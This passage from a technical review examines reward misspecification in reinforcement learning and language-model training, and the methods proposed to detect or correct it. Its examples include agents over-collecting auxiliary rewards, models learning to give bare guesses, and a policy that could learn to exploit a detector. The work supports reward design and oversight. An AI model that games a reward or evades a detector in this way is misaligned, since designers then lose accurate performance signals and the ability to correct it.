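At the inner level, an ordinary learning algorithm, Alg, trains a policy $\theta$ on the blend. At the outer level, $J(\theta)$ measures how much primary reward that policy earns, and the method adjusts the blend to increase it. If the auxiliary reward makes the policy worse at the primary task, $J$ falls and the outer level can reduce $w$ to zero or below. The term $\lambda\gamma$ penalises a high discount factor and so favours blends that give useful feedback quickly.

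To know which way to move $w$, the method multiplies two effects:

$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dw}$$

The first factor is how a change in the policy would affect the primary reward, and the second is how the trained policy would change if $w$ changed. The method estimates the second without storing every step of the inner training, by using the fact that the policy stops changing when training converges. In practice, the method stops the inner training after a set number of updates, so the estimate is approximate.

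Gupta and colleagues compared the method with a plain sum of the rewards and with a potential-based version of the auxiliary reward. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the auxiliary reward rewards it for following either a good controller or the opposite of one. In MountainCar, the agent gets a reward of 1 for driving a car to the top of a hill. It also gets a bonus, either for accelerating in the direction it is already moving, which works well, or for speed alone.

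| Task and auxiliary reward | Plain sum | Potential-based | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good advice | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, bad advice | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, good advice | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, bonus for speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The scores count only primary reward. The learned weights lowered the score slightly when the advice was good and prevented a collapse when it was bad. With a plain sum, the designer needed to know in advance whether the advice was good.

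The potential-based scores look strange. In every row except the speed bonus, the auxiliary reward depends on actions as well as states, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it. Good advice in CartPole gives a reward of 5 for each correct action. Potential-based shaping replaces this with the discounted difference between consecutive steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run of correct actions then gives $0.99 \times 5 - 5 = -0.05$ per step, so the agent is penalized for following good advice. Reversing the advice reverses the sign. The speed bonus depends only on the state, so its score of 0.00 needs another explanation. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that adjust the policy directly, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. It may therefore do little to help such an agent find a rare reward.

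Another experiment is closer to over-collection. On a small grid, reaching the goal gave a reward of 100 and ended the episode, while a bonus of 50 for entering the centre was meant to mark progress. At $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping out of the centre and back in forever gives a discounted return of about 2,500. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to do this and failed to solve the task. BARFI learned a negative weight for the centre bonus, and its agent reached the goal. When an auxiliary reward was misleading only near the start, BARFI cancelled it there and kept it near the goal, which no single value of $w$ could have done.

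In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the only error was in how the reward terms were weighted. The robot earned reward for moving forward and lost some for the force it applied to its joints. All the methods learned with the usual penalty on force. When Gupta and colleagues made that penalty four times as large, only the versions with learned weights made progress.

These are good results for a method that doesn't need a model of the designer, but they depend on a primary reward that is correct and that the agent sometimes receives. CoastRunners gave no reward for finishing the race, so an outer level that evaluated policies by the game's score would have rated circling highly.

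The method is limited when rewards are rare. If neither the current policy nor small changes to it ever reach the goal, $dJ/d\theta$ is zero, so the product above gives no information about $w$. Suppose an agent succeeds in one episode in a thousand. The outer level used three new episodes for each update in these experiments, so about 3 updates in 1,000 would include a success. In the others, only the $-\lambda\gamma$ term would have an effect, lowering the discount factor and making a distant goal count for even less.

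BARFI does begin with a warm-up on the plain sum, so a helpful auxiliary reward may bring the agent to its first successes. A misleading one may keep it away from them. That is awkward, because designers most need auxiliary rewards when the primary one is rare. Verma's first software-repair run, in which the model hardly ever fixed a bug, would have given the outer level very little to work with. (Gating auxiliary credit on success has the same difficulty until the first success arrives.)

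### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

A cheaper approach is to reduce the value of any action whose reward seems unreliable, without working out the right reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses two signs of unreliability. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and $\sigma_m$ is how much they differ. Three annotators also rate the rewards, and $\sigma_h$ is how much their ratings differ. With the settings in the experiments, an action with average estimated value $\mu$ gets the score

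$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

and the agent usually takes the action with the highest score. This discount is separate from $\gamma$.

The formula penalizes uncertainty only when $\mu$ is positive. Suppose two actions both have an estimated value of −4. If there is no disagreement about the first, it scores −4. If the disagreements about the second add up to 3, it scores −1, so the agent prefers the more uncertain action. Singha's proofs about the score assume positive values, but the grids in the experiments also give a negative reward for each step, so values can be negative.

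On a 10 × 10 grid, reaching the goal gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and the agent lost 0.1 for each step. Three traps gave a reward of 4 per visit, although they were bad under the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, stepping in and out of a trap forever is worth about 40, so the disagreement about a trap has to exceed 3 before reaching the goal can be worth more. Over the last 100 episodes, agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, visited traps 4,289.5 times on average. Uncertainty discounting reduced this by 93.6 per cent, to 274. Three methods that limit policy changes or penalise unfamiliar actions, but do not account for uncertainty about the reward, did no better than DQN.

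A direct walk to the goal would earn about 8 points, but the agents with discounting averaged 1.23. If every episode ran for 100 steps, with each trap visit earning 4 points and every other step losing 0.1, then 2.74 trap visits per episode would earn $4.1 \times 2.74 - 10 = 1.23$. The same formula reproduces the averages for the four other methods in the comparison, without any reward for reaching the goal. (Singha gives the step limit as 80, so the episodes may have been longer than described.) Most likely, none of the agents was finishing the task, and discounting stopped the over-collection without getting the agents to the goal.

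Results on a 6 × 6 grid are harder to interpret. Trap visits fell from 16.2 per episode to about zero, and Singha reports that the agent eventually converged on the goal. The agent's observed return of 9.1 is about what a direct route would earn, but its true return of −4.0 is exactly what it would get for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but these figures differ by 13.1.

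Comparisons on the small grid suggest that acting on uncertainty matters more than measuring it. Agents that computed both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount for them still visited the trap 13.5 times. Discounting only for disagreement between value estimates reduced this to 4 visits, and discounting only for annotator disagreement reduced it to 9.

Singha also tried the method on simulated walking robots. In Walker2d, standard methods reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator. The discounted agent stayed near 110, close to the 108.3 earned by a reference policy trained with a penalty on jerky movement. This doesn't prove that the two walk similarly, because a robot that had learned less could also score 110. Using five value estimates made training take two to three times as much computation.

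The annotators were programs whose ratings helped the method considerably. One rated rewards almost exactly by the true objective, another rated the traps slightly too high, and the third rated them erratically, so the annotators disagreed most where the reward was wrong. Real annotators might share the designer's mistaken belief and all rate a trap at 4. Then $\sigma_h$ would be zero, and $\sigma_m$ would tend to shrink as the agent visited the trap and its estimates converged, so the discount would fade while the agent kept collecting the reward.

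## Can a bad reward be caught before training?

A designer can learn a lot about a reward without training an agent, because the reward formula determines the return of any run. The designer can write down a few possible runs, add up the rewards in each, and check whether the run they want has the highest return. P25 could have found the flaw in the Hungry Thirsty reward by comparing the return from 200 steps of drinking with the return from a few rounds of eating and drinking.

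Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks of this kind and applied them to the driving rewards in their survey. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
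| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two runs the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained agent misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
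| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's performance | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 failed |

The denominators differ because Knox and colleagues examined only ten publications in full detail, and one of those described a task where collisions seemed impossible. Some verdicts are subjective. For the fifth check, for example, they compared each reward with their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel use, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience.

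The eighth check flags missing details because nobody can check a reward properly without them. In the earlier example, an item worth 0.1 was harmless at a discount factor of 0.99 but made circling the best policy at 0.999.

### Outcomes and ways of achieving them

To check for shaping, the designer asks whether each term in the reward measures an outcome they want or a way of achieving it. In driving, arriving, avoiding collisions and saving fuel are outcomes, while staying in the centre of the lane and steering straight are ways of driving. Knox and colleagues found one reward with a term for keeping the turn signal off, which is also a way of driving.

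An agent may improve its score by trading one reward term for another. If time and fuel are weighted correctly, a slower trip that saves enough fuel is better overall. But a slower trip that keeps the car closer to the centre of the lane may score higher without being better for anyone. A shaping term passes the check if the designer uses a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or has a persuasive argument that the term is safe. Of the publications examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those discussed any guarantee.

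The check doesn't help with an auxiliary quantity that the designer really wants. Brevity is an outcome, so a brevity reward passes the check at any weight. To find a wrong weight, the designer has to compare whole runs.

### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would agree on which run is better.

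One reward that Knox and colleagues list comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for every metre it gains along the route and 0.05 for every km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 points if it moves fully onto the sidewalk or fully into the other lane, and 0.00002 points if a collision damages it completely. Suppose the car drives 500 metres of a 1 km route, then leaves its lane and is destroyed in a crash at 60 km/h. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, for a total of about 501. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher.

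The assumed length of the route hardly affects this result, because a crash anywhere past the first few metres earns more reward than staying parked. For staying parked to score higher than a crash at 500 metres, the penalty for total damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual size. For a crash at 900 metres, it would have to exceed 901.

A car trained on this reward wouldn't necessarily aim to crash, since completing the route earns 1,003. The wrong order matters when the car might not complete the route. Staying parked is then the safe option, but even a certain crash earns more reward.

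### The risk that a reward implies

Two of the nine rewards did rank the parked car above the crash. The third check tests whether they did so by a wide enough margin. It finds the chance of success $p$ at which the reward is the same, on average, for attempting the trip and for staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

This $p$ is called the indifference point. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, a crash comes after 2 seconds, and a car that stays put runs out of time after 20. The returns are then 0.8, −10.1 and −1, so

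$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835$$

A car that crashes on nearly one attempt in six therefore still scores higher by attempting the crossing than by waiting. Because the crossings are so short, this crash rate amounts to one collision every 0.11 km.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious of them would still favour driving over staying parked at about 2,000 times that driver's collision rate. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

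By the same equation, a designer who would accept one crash in a thousand crossings needs a collision penalty of about 1,800 instead of 10. A designer who chose 10 because it is ten times the reward for success was probably thinking about how bad a crash is, not how often one might happen.

One reasonable objection to such large penalties is that an agent that crashes often early in training may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both suggestions keep the true reward separate from whatever helps the agent learn. But a reward that passes this check may still need this kind of help before an agent can learn from it.

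The check also applies to side rewards. In the 200-step example, the agent would risk up to a $w/10$ chance of missing the finish to collect one more item, so a designer who would tolerate only a 1 per cent chance should set $w$ no higher than 0.1.

Knox and colleagues found a similar problem with rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting. They would much rather use the second taxi. To avoid choosing weights by feel, they suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation already puts a value on preventing a death, \$11.6 million in 2020, though a passenger's discomfort would be harder to price.

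### Checking a suspected loophole

The loophole check normally needs a trained agent, but a short trial run may be enough. When the agent does something undesirable, the designer compares the return of that run with the return of the same run without the bad behaviour. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

Suppose an agent in the 200-step example collects 30 items worth 0.1 each and then finishes, for a return of 13. Finishing without waiting returns 10, so the reward encourages waiting. In DoorKey, the agents that kept picking up their key earned less than they could have by solving the puzzle, so a designer would need to look at the learning algorithm instead.

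### Scoring the agreement

A single wrong comparison shows that a reward has a flaw but not how widespread the disagreement is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person ranks several trajectories, the designer ranks them again by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

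$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

In the earlier 200-step example, finishing is worth 10 and each item is worth $w$. Run A finishes at once with no items, run B collects 30 items and finishes at the last moment, and run C collects 40 items and never finishes. A person who wants the task done promptly ranks them A, B, C from best to worst.

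| Item value $w$ | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Order by return | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.3 | 0.4 | B, A, C | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 19 | 12 | B, C, A | −1/3 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 55 | 60 | C, B, A | −1 |

At $w = 0.3$, the two rankings agree on one pair (B above C) and disagree on two, so the coefficient is −1/3. At $w = 0.01$, they disagree only about A and B, and the coefficient is 1/3. Lowering the weight further can't raise it, because B has a higher return than A for every positive $w$. The reward doesn't penalize time. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the returns at $w = 0.01$ become 9.5 for A, 8.3 for B and −1.6 for C, and the coefficient is 1. Any penalty above $w/5$ per step gives the same coefficient, as long as $w$ is below 1.

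The coefficient doesn't measure how badly an agent would behave. It changes sign at $w = 0.25$, where C overtakes A, but B has the highest return on both sides of that point. The most important change for the task comes at $w = 1$, where never finishing begins to give the highest return.

A reward can also contain a serious error when its coefficient is fairly high. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with four options for a car: a safe trip worth 10, staying parked for 0, a crash at −50, and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of the crash. The gamble averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked to a one-in-ten chance of a crash but agree with the reward on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

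The coefficient has the advantage that harmless changes to the reward don't affect it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping then subtracts the same amount from both returns on average. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient either.

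### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty environment. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two rewards matched it better. Each participant did this with the rewards alone, with each reward's coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings. A reward counted as better if the agents trained on it did better on the task metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

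| Information given | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

With the rewards alone, 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance. They also took about twice as long as with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

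This was an easy test for the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that the researchers used to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking might be less reliable. Participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. The study shows that the coefficient is easy to use and that, in this small task, it usually identifies the better of two rewards.

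Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners had to choose all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the return that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

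Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when the designer had not ($p = 0.042$). Designers who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload. Both groups could see which pairs their weights got wrong, so the benefit presumably came from summarising the comparisons in one number.

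The groups were very small, though. The control group had five people, and its average success rate was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, those figures are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked as often, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

Tuning was still slow, with an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The same work therefore introduces Soft-TAC, which learns the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient:

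$$\text{average of } y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big)$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. On Lunar Lander, the learned rewards gave a success rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the usual method of learning from preferences, but the difference was not significant. The environment's own reward gave a success rate of 1.00.

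The tanh function levels off, so a pair that the current reward gets badly wrong has almost no influence on the weights. This helps when the person made a mistake. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the aim was fast laps, such pairs limited the usual method's weight on progress to 0.5. Soft-TAC raised that weight to 7.0, and its agents averaged 271 seconds per lap instead of 278.

But a severe case of over-collection can also look like a badly wrong pair. With $\alpha = 1$ and items worth 1.5, run C's return exceeds run A's by 50. The slope of tanh is practically zero at that difference, so the preference for A would hardly lower the item's weight. A smaller $\alpha$ or a better starting weight would avoid this, but the designer would first have to know there was a problem.

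### Searching for environments where the reward fails

A designer can also look for trouble by changing the environment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the search. Their method builds on inverse reward design and treats every reward the designer writes as evidence about the true one. It works in rounds:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in the current environments.
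2. The program updates its probabilities for many possible true rewards.
3. It samples some new environments and estimates how much the designer's response to each would reduce its uncertainty.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward to work there too.

An environment tends to be informative when the rewards still under consideration lead to different behaviour in it. The earlier agent couldn't tell whether items were worth 2 or nothing. The designer's response to the original training route would add no information, because both rewards produce the same run there. If items reappear away from the route, a reward of 2 per item leads the agent to collect them until time runs out, while a reward of nothing leads it to the goal. A reliable response would settle which reward is right, so the program would propose that environment.

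He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted terms. They could use about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for the final test, where the other cars tended to start closer. For comparison, they also chose environments at random or by which had the most nearby obstacles.

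With simulated designers, the method recovered better rewards than either alternative. One informative environment was a fairly empty road where the current reward led the car to crash. Crowded roads were not the most useful, probably because the designer had already dealt with obvious hazards.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. No true reward was available, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and harsh braking or steering. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. This result appears only in a chart, so it supports the method but doesn't show how much it helps. Some of the proposed environments also led to near misses that broke none of the seven rules, which a search for rule violations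 alone would not have found.

The search can miss rare faults because each round considered only 64 randomly drawn environments. If one environment in a thousand exposes a fault, a round has only about a 6 per cent chance of including one, and nine rounds have about a 44 per cent chance. The method also can't find a fault if the simulator can't produce an environment that exposes it. For example, He and Dragan's program could move cars and cones, but it couldn't create new kinds of objects. The planned runs lasted only ten steps, too short to reveal an exploit that increases the reward only after more steps.

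The program's prior can be as unreliable as the designer's. If the program's prior includes only item values of 1.5 and 2, the 200-step environment would appear uninformative because both values lead to the same run there, and the program would have no reason to propose it.

### Failures that would pass

Comparing runs can catch a bad item reward only if someone or something first produces a run in which over-collecting raises the return. If the designer compares run A with a run that wanders, finds three items and never finishes, the returns at $w = 0.3$ are 10 and 0.9, and the coefficient is a perfect 1. OpenAI's researchers could have taken a minute to compare circling the lagoon with finishing the race, if they had thought of circling.

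Muslimani and colleagues recommend using agents partly trained on different rewards to get more varied runs. It would be sensible to train one of these agents on the auxiliary reward alone, to show what heavy collection looks like. Muslimani and colleagues also found that 12 trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, which suggests that a small sample can represent a larger one. But an exploit missing from all 1,200 would also be missing from the 12.

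Even a complete set of runs can't reveal a learning problem. Li and colleagues trained language models to be right and brief. Suppose a person ranks the answers, from best to worst, as right and short, right but long, short but wrong, and long and wrong. With equal weights on correctness and brevity, these earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. Five of the six pairs agree with the person's ranking and one ties, so the coefficient is 0.91, even though the tie is between a correct solution and a bare guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the coefficient is 1. Yet Qwen3-4B learned to write bare guesses with both sets of weights.

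## Can over-collection be detected during or after training?

Logging each reward separately during training would have exposed the models that learned to write bare guesses, although checking the reward formula in advance would not have. In most of Li and colleagues' failed runs, a growing share of answers earned the auxiliary reward and accuracy fell, but the total reward kept rising.

An invented example shows why the total isn't enough. Two language models each earn 1 point for a right answer and 1 for a short one, and the designer measures both shares at five points in training:

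| Measurement | Total, both models | Model A: right | Model A: short | Model B: right | Model B: short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The two models have identical total rewards, but model A ends up right 70 per cent of the time, while model B peaks at 50 per cent and falls to 25. Model B's total keeps rising during that fall because it gains short answers faster than it loses right ones. A designer with separate figures for right answers and short answers would see the problem at the fourth measurement and could go back to the third.

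The designer needs to track both accuracy and the share of short answers. The share of short answers rises in both models, so a rise alone doesn't show that something is wrong. Accuracy also varies a little by chance. Li and colleagues put the noise in their own measurements at about 0.02, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 would mean very little, but a drop to 0.40 while short answers double is a strong warning.

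Over-collection doesn't always push accuracy below where it started. The DoorKey agents that kept picking up their key never learned the task, so their success rate could not fall, and Qwen3-4B, trained on correctness and brevity, still finished above its starting accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore say a run has collapsed when the auxiliary behaviour takes over and accuracy ends far below that of a model trained on correctness alone. This test is better, but it requires a second training run.

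The log should also count the agent's actions, because the total auxiliary reward can be misleading. The DoorKey agents' satiation reward was negative even while they kept picking up their key, so a chart of that reward would have made it look as if they were collecting too little.

In rubric-based training, where a model earns points for each item on a list of criteria, designers need to log each item's score separately. This holds even if they use Rubric Dropout, a proposed safeguard that leaves out random items during training. When Li and colleagues tried it with the brevity reward, accuracy ended at 54 per cent of the correctness-only level on Qwen3-1.7B and 40 per cent on Qwen3-4B. With the negative-answer reward, accuracy ended at 9 and 97 per cent of that level, respectively.

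### When the task metric is flawed or expensive

None of this works if the task metric has the same flaw as the reward. If a faulty marker accepted any negative number, it would record perfect accuracy for the Qwen3-4B model that gave only negative answers. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because they counted thumbs ratings, as the reward did. The metric should come from a different check, run on problems kept out of training.

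If the metric is expensive but can still be measured, a small sample may be enough. If people mark 200 answers at each measurement, Model B's fall from 50 to 25 per cent would be about five times the standard error of the difference. A fall from 50 to 47 per cent would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but a severe purpose violation usually causes a much larger fall.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

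In traffic control or epidemic policy, the designer may seldom or never see the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task in which the detector has no access to it. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic.

The researchers built the task from their traffic and COVID-19 experiments, with a small or medium-sized model as the trusted policy. One researcher labelled the other policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

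Their detectors run the unknown policy and stop at regular intervals to compare its action probabilities, $P$, with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation, $Q$. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2$$

The distance between the two policies is 0 if they agree exactly and 1 if they have no action in common. If the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

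The detector then scores each run by either the mean or the range of its distances. The choice matters when a policy misbehaves only briefly. If the policies agree in 26 of a traffic run's 27 comparisons and differ by 0.4 in the other, the mean is only 0.015, but the range is 0.4.

Pan and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

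| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong ontology | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong ontology | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

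Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. Picking the best detector for each row would give at least 71 per cent on every row, but a designer would need the labels to choose it. The samples are also very small. The first row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so a detector scoring 81 per cent ordered 17 of them correctly.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. In the first row, all three detectors scored 0.824 at their best threshold. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them were problematic.

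A more basic limitation is that these detectors measure difference from a trusted policy, not harm. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a much better policy might also look anomalous. The detectors also compare the two policies in situations that the unknown policy has reached, where the trusted policy may have little experience. For example, a boat trained to follow the course may never have seen the lagoon. Pan and colleagues add that designers could use a detector's score in training to discourage bad behaviour, but that the agent would then learn to exploit any weakness in the detector.

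### Training on each reward alone

Before training a model on the combined reward, Li and colleagues make one copy of it for each reward, train each copy briefly on that reward alone, and measure how far it has moved from the original. They expect a reward that invites a shortcut to move the model furthest, so they treat the reward that moves it least as primary and use it to control the gate.

Their measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per token:

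$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{average of } \log\big(\pi_T(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)}{\text{average number of tokens in } y}$$

The averages are over answers $y$ written by the trained copy. $\pi_T(y)$ is the probability that the copy writes $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model does. The forward divergence instead averages over answers from the original model, with the ratio inverted.

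The direction matters because a shortcut may be very rare in the original model. Suppose a copy writes a bare guess 90 per cent of the time, and the original model did so once in 1,000 answers. Without dividing by length, the reverse divergence is about 5.9 and the forward divergence about 2.3. If the original model guessed only once in a million answers, the reverse divergence rises to about 12.1, but the forward divergence stays at about 2.3. The forward divergence is averaged over the original model's answers, which hardly ever include the guess, so it barely reflects how rare the guess was.

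The probes used 300 training steps with batches of 32, compared with 500 steps and batches of 256 in the main runs, so each probe needed about 7.5 per cent as many samples. In every comparison, the auxiliary reward moved the model further than correctness did. The table gives the ratio between the two:

| Auxiliary reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Negative answers | 23.4 | 2.8 |
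| Program runs in under 60 ms | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Program runs in under 3 ms | 16.2 | 20.6 |

The gap was a factor of 2.8 to 23 in maths and 12 to 21 in programming. The forward divergence was much less reliable. For brevity on Qwen3-4B, it was 0.15 for the brevity copy and 0.68 for the correctness copy, so relying on it would have meant picking brevity as the primary reward.

All eight choices were correct, which is encouraging, but the smallest gap, 2.8, is less convincing than it looks. The correctness reward was the same in both maths settings, yet its drift on Qwen3-4B was nearly twice as large in one (1.01) as in the other (0.52).

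The brevity result also depends on dividing drift by answer length, which Li and colleagues do to make short and long answers comparable. The brevity copy of Qwen3-4B drifted more per token than the correctness copy (4.18 versus 1.01). But if its answers were 9 tokens long and the correctness copy's were 300, it would have drifted less per answer (about 38 versus 303).

The method assumes that at least one reward has no shortcut that was rare in the original model. It could also choose the wrong reward if the auxiliary behaviour was already common. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite and 5 per cent are right. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, a copy that has fully learned a behaviour drifts by minus the natural logarithm of the behaviour's original probability. The drift is 0.7 for politeness and 3.0 for correctness, so the method would treat politeness as the primary reward.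 Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a reward matches what the designer wants.

Drift might also help to monitor the main run, though the evidence comes only from a simulation with bell curves. A model that is learning properly also moves away from its starting point, so an exploit must stand out from ordinary learning to be detected. Li and colleagues shifted a whole curve by one standard deviation to represent ordinary learning, then moved 5 per cent of it far away to represent an exploit. The exploit raised the forward divergence by 11 per cent and the reverse divergence by 143 per cent. When the ordinary shift was twice as large, the exploit raised the reverse divergence by only 31 per cent.

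### Checking several scores at once

Sometimes a designer has several imperfect reward models and no task metric. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* when training Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which makes images from written prompts. Of their four reward models, CLIP and ICT measure how well an image fits the prompt, while HPS and HP predict which image people would prefer.

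After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3 per cent and ICT by 6.2 per cent, but HPS had fallen by 2.8 per cent and HP by 4.4 per cent. The average score still rose by about 1.6 per cent, so a designer who looked only at the average would have missed the declines.

Ba and colleagues propose two measures that compare the trained model's result with the original model's on each prompt. The joint domination rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's result is better on every score, and the joint collapse rate is the share on which it is worse on every score. If four scores each rose or fell at random, both rates would be 6.25 per cent.

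| Trained on | Beat the original on HPS | Joint domination | Joint collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 46.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS alone | 88.3% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 83.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

With equal weights, the model beat the original on HPS for 83 per cent of prompts, but on the other three scores it did so for between 47 and 52 per cent. This looks like over-collection of one reward. HPS was one of the two weaker scorers. It matched people's preferences 73 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for ICT and HP.

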